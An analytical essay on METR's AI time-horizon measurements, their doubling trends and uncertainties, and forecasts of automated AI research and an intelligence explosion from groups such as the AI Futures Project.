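A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a set success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours should succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The two hours describe the difficulty of the task, and the model usually finishes several times faster.

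Most of the tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has to be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. An AI system then attempts each task six times.

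Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs, the chance that the model succeeds is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 per cent horizon. The constant b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80 per cent horizon, h × 0.25^(1/b).

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Those figures imply a b of about 0.81. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete about a quarter of eight-hour tasks, and its 99 per cent horizon would be about half a minute. METR does not report 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

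A 50 per cent horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The trend and its revisions

METR introduced the 50 per cent time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the time human experts typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. The best models then had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR added that growth might have sped up in 2024.

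METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and measured 14 models again. The estimated doubling time depended on the choice of tasks as well as the starting year.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

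The top row is a weak test of the new tasks, because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023. The trend in the second row became steeper because the new tasks lowered the scores of early GPT-4 models by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent.

Long tasks are the weakest part of the data. Of the 31 tasks that should take a person at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five and relied on estimates for the others. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) describes the consequences. In January, Cotra extended the trend from a horizon of about five hours and got a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, and gave a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95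 per cent range from 5.3 to 66. At one doubling every 3.6 months, it would take 13 months to get from the bottom of that range to the top. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

In November, METR published new measurements in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report in The Information, states that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours, and that this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The horizon therefore reached the optimistic end of Cotra's range before the year was over.

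The growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR's professionals were all unusually slow, every horizon would be too long by the same factor and the growth rate would stay the same. The growth rate would be wrong only if the professionals who tried the hard tasks differed in skill from those who tried the easy ones, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

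### A worked extrapolation

Suppose that the 50 per cent horizon was 40 hours on 20 November 2026, and a forecaster wants to know when it will reach a working year, or 2,000 hours. That is 50 times as long, so it takes log2(50) ≈ 5.6 doublings. The 80 per cent horizon would take another 2.5 doublings to reach 2,000 hours if the ratio between the two horizons stays at about 5.5, as it was for GPT-5.

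| Doubling time | Basis | One-year tasks at 50% success | One-year tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | April 2028 | November 2028 |
| 110 days | The November 2026 figure | August 2028 | April 2029 |
| 131 days | METR's trend since 2023 | November 2028 | October 2029 |
| 196 days | METR's trend since 2019 | November 2029 | March 2031 |

The dates span almost three years. If the estimate of today's horizon were off by a factor of 2.3, they would move by another four months at a doubling time of 110 days, or eight months at 196 days. The steepest trend is also based on less than three years of data, about as long as the period it has to forecast. In Farmer and Lafond's tests of cost curves, errors in the estimated slope matter as much as new shocks when the forecast covers as long a period as the data.

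None of this shows what an AI system with a one-year horizon could do. If automating AI research requires three-year tasks, the forecast needs 1.6 more doublings than it does for one year, or 3.6 fewer if one-month tasks are enough.

### What task length leaves out

METR's professionals start each task without knowing the project, as a new hire would, so a "two-hour" task might take much less time for someone who does know it. The tasks also have clear goals that a program can check. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. In other fields, time horizons have grown at similar rates but from very different levels.

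The November measurements included work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one test, models designed new evaluations for METR to use, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. At Epoch AI, Hong gave six leading models real tasks from the organisation's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

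In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap between AI's ability on METR's tasks and at real work. Naam calculated 80 per cent horizons from figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI for research. Horizons inferred from METR's trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because Naam inferred the METR horizons from the models' scores on a general capability index, and because company staff know their projects much better than METR's professionals know theirs, which shortens the human times. But a factor of 33 is only about five doublings, so if ability at real work grows as fast as METR's measure, it is about a year and a half behind. Naam adds that the gap widened between June and October, which would mean that ability at real work is also growing more slowly.

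Some writers treat the horizon as a measure of capability in general. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) extends the 80 per cent horizon at one doubling every seven months and concludes that AI in 2030 will be "200 times more capable than GPT-5". The trend implies that the length of task will grow 200-fold, from 25 minutes to about 83 hours, or two working weeks. If b stays at 0.81, a 200-fold longer horizon raises the odds of success on any given task by a factor of about 75. On a task that GPT-5 completes half the time, the success rate rises from 50 to 99 per cent, which is less than double. All three figures describe the same change, and the data provide no reason to prefer 200. The paper does note that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks.

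Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that this problem affects every measure of AI ability. Measuring how much better one model is than another requires a scale on which each step means the same amount, as a degree Celsius does for temperature, and no such scale exists. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found direct evidence of uneven steps in METR's data. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models crossed this easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so part of their rapid progress in those years may come from the scale. The easy stretch does not explain the growth since then, from one hour to a working week.

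### Why some forecasters bend the curve upward

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, used a faster-than-exponential curve through these points, in which each doubling takes less time than the last.

There is a respectable argument for expecting AI's task horizon to grow faster than exponentially. Long projects mostly need the same skills as somewhat shorter ones, such as planning, noticing mistakes and changing course. Someone who can run a six-month project can usually run a year-long one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-hour tasks requires many new abilities. Also, if AI ever matches skilled people at tasks of every length, its horizon will have no upper limit. Exponential growth never reaches that point, so any forecast that ends with AI matching people at everything must include faster growth at some stage.

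The trouble is that the bend largely determines the date. If the first doubling takes d and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, all the doublings together take

d + 0.9d + 0.81d + ... = d / (1 − 0.9) = 10d

If the first doubling takes 110 days and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the last, the time horizon becomes infinite after three years, whether it starts at one minute or one week. If each doubling takes 5 per cent less time, this takes six years, and if the doubling time stays constant, the horizon never becomes infinite. Measurements as noisy as METR's can't distinguish these cases within a few doublings. METR compared several curves on data up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola. The doubling time has shortened since then, but a single change in how developers train models, such as the turn to reinforcement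 learning, could have caused that even if doubling times aren't steadily shrinking.

In the thread where tdo posted GPT-5's scores, one reader pointed out that the upward-bending line in the *AI 2027* scenario reached an 80 per cent horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, almost ten times GPT-5's 25 minutes, and called this strong evidence against it. Lifland and Kokotajlo, both members of the project, graded the scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 per cent. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

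In August 2026 the group stopped relying on time horizons as its main guide. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says this was because nobody knows which horizon, if any, corresponds to an AI that can replace a company's programmers, and because people disagree strongly about how far to bend the curve. The group now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it, the gain is 0.5, and the group estimates how long that gain takes to double. This avoids the problem of task length, but relies on people to judge how much faster they work.

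### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project sharply changed its forecasts in the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, published on 10 November 2026. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The group also sees a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

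Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone speeds up progress 1.7-fold, which would put the world five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. Their own model had given that outcome at most a 4 per cent chance.

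They then dated the superhuman researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's skill at choosing research directions in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up that each gain in general capability brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
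| Keep only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the methods share much of their evidence, some of which comes from a single company. The last row also uses only the small share of simulated histories in which AI sped up research faster than the group had thought likely. When the group also required those histories to match an estimate for May 2026, the predicted date moved later. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They acknowledge that the modelling may contain errors and that they cannot firmly explain why the earlier model failed.

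Outsiders can't fully check the central estimate either. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from METR's assessment, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the conclusion as consistent with the companies' own reports and stresses that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the published graph and found that it also fits a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. On that reading, progress has still accelerated, but by less than the simple trend suggests.

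Ege Erdil, another AI forecaster, expects a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. Full automation is a more demanding milestone than automated research, so the 2027 and 2040 dates refer to different events. The clearer disagreement is over AI that outperforms every human expert. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields such AI before 2029 at about 20 per cent, while Lifland and colleagues give such AI at least a 35 per cent chance of arriving before 2028.

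People who accept the feedback loop can still disagree by a decade about when it will take off. Li and colleagues give an example in which the returns ratio has about a 74 per cent chance of exceeding one, the level above which automated research accelerates. If it does, the median wait for takeoff is 17 months, but there is still a 15 per cent chance of more than five years and a 7 per cent chance of more than ten. The long waits come from ratios only just above one.

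### Up to automated research, and past it

Lifland and colleagues can estimate when the superhuman researcher will arrive by extending recent trends a year or so, a period in which people still direct most of the research. To forecast what happens after that, they need to account for how automation changes the pace of research, as their full model does. Yudkowsky's objection to Moore's law applies to this second forecast, so a trend line alone can't support it.

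The two steps are no longer sharply separate. If METR is right that AI already causes most of the recent acceleration, the latest slope partly reflects a process that has begun to change. A straight line through recent data assumes that AI's contribution stays at its current level, so the dates it gives are probably too late, unless research runs into a new obstacle.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) also combine measured trends with a causal argument. They calculated, partly from an informal estimate by Anthropic, that larger training runs, better algorithms and improvements after pretraining together had the same effect as increasing computation more than 30-fold every year. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year.

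The causal claim is that research effort drives technological progress and that AI can substitute for human researchers. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose human effort is 100 units and grows by 4 per cent a year, while AI effort starts at one unit and grows tenfold.

| Year | Human effort | AI effort | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 104 | 10 | 114 | 13% |
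| 2 | 108 | 100 | 208 | 83% |
| 3 | 112 | 1,000 | 1,112 | 434% |

Human and AI effort each grow at a constant rate, but their total starts growing much faster once AI effort rivals human effort. Hanson's new growth modes emerge from the old economy in the same way. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

This is a better argument than extending the record of past inventions, because it includes a mechanism that would make that record a poor guide. It also needs more assumptions. Progress does not rise in step with effort, because ideas get harder to find, and AI effort helps only if it covers the work that is holding research up. In November 2026, judgement was still a weak point for AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress will be uneven, with mathematics and computer science speeding up more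 than drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow and expensive.

### How soon a bend would show

Li and colleagues study how early people could tell that progress has left the old curve. In their model, improvements to AI software arrive at random, and each multiplies the software's quality by the same factor. The average wait for the next improvement stays constant under steady exponential growth, but in an explosion each improvement shortens it by a fixed proportion. An observer records a set number of waits and then decides which process is at work, with at most a 5 per cent chance of being wrong in either case.

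The table assumes an initial doubling time of 4.5 months and uses Chan and colleagues' central estimates for how strongly progress feeds on itself. The time left runs from the observer's decision until the formula reaches infinity.

| Each improvement multiplies quality by | Improvements needed | Average time to observe them | Average time left | 90% range of time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 9.4 to 10.8 months |
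| 1.1 | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 4.4 to 6.9 months |
| 2 | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 0.9 to 2.8 months |
| 10 | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | 0.1 to 0.6 months |

Many small improvements give more warning than a few large ones. If each improvement affects the pace one eighth as much, an observer needs to see only about four times as many to be sure that progress is accelerating, because the effects accumulate and later waits between improvements differ more and more from the first. Small improvements also arrive much more often. If progress comes in leaps, most of the explosion is over before anyone has seen enough leaps to be sure.

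Li and colleagues present these figures as illustrations of their theorems, not as forecasts, and nobody knows which row is closest to reality. The test is also unrealistically easy, because its observer sees every improvement when it happens, knows the old rate exactly, and knows how much faster progress would become in an explosion. Real observers see model releases and noisy test scores. Li and colleagues' calculations suggest that an observer who doesn't know the old rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though they have not proved this. But a real observer can also look at other evidence, such as how much of a company's research AI does, and does not have to wait for faster progress to show up in the curve.

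The same model can be used to calculate how early safety work has to start. Suppose each improvement doubles quality and a safety measure takes twelve months to put in place. To be 95 per cent sure of finishing before the explosion, people have to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. The illustration begins with an expected doubling time of 4.5 months, so people who started then would be less than 95 per cent sure of finishing in time.

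Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent monitoring that can detect sudden breaks in trends as well as extend them. They suggest that planners who expect a long wait should reconsider when AI can independently complete software projects that last several weeks, or when it substantially automates more than half of AI research. METR's latest horizon, about one working week, is a few doublings short of the first threshold. Anthropic's August figure of 26 per cent is about half the second threshold.
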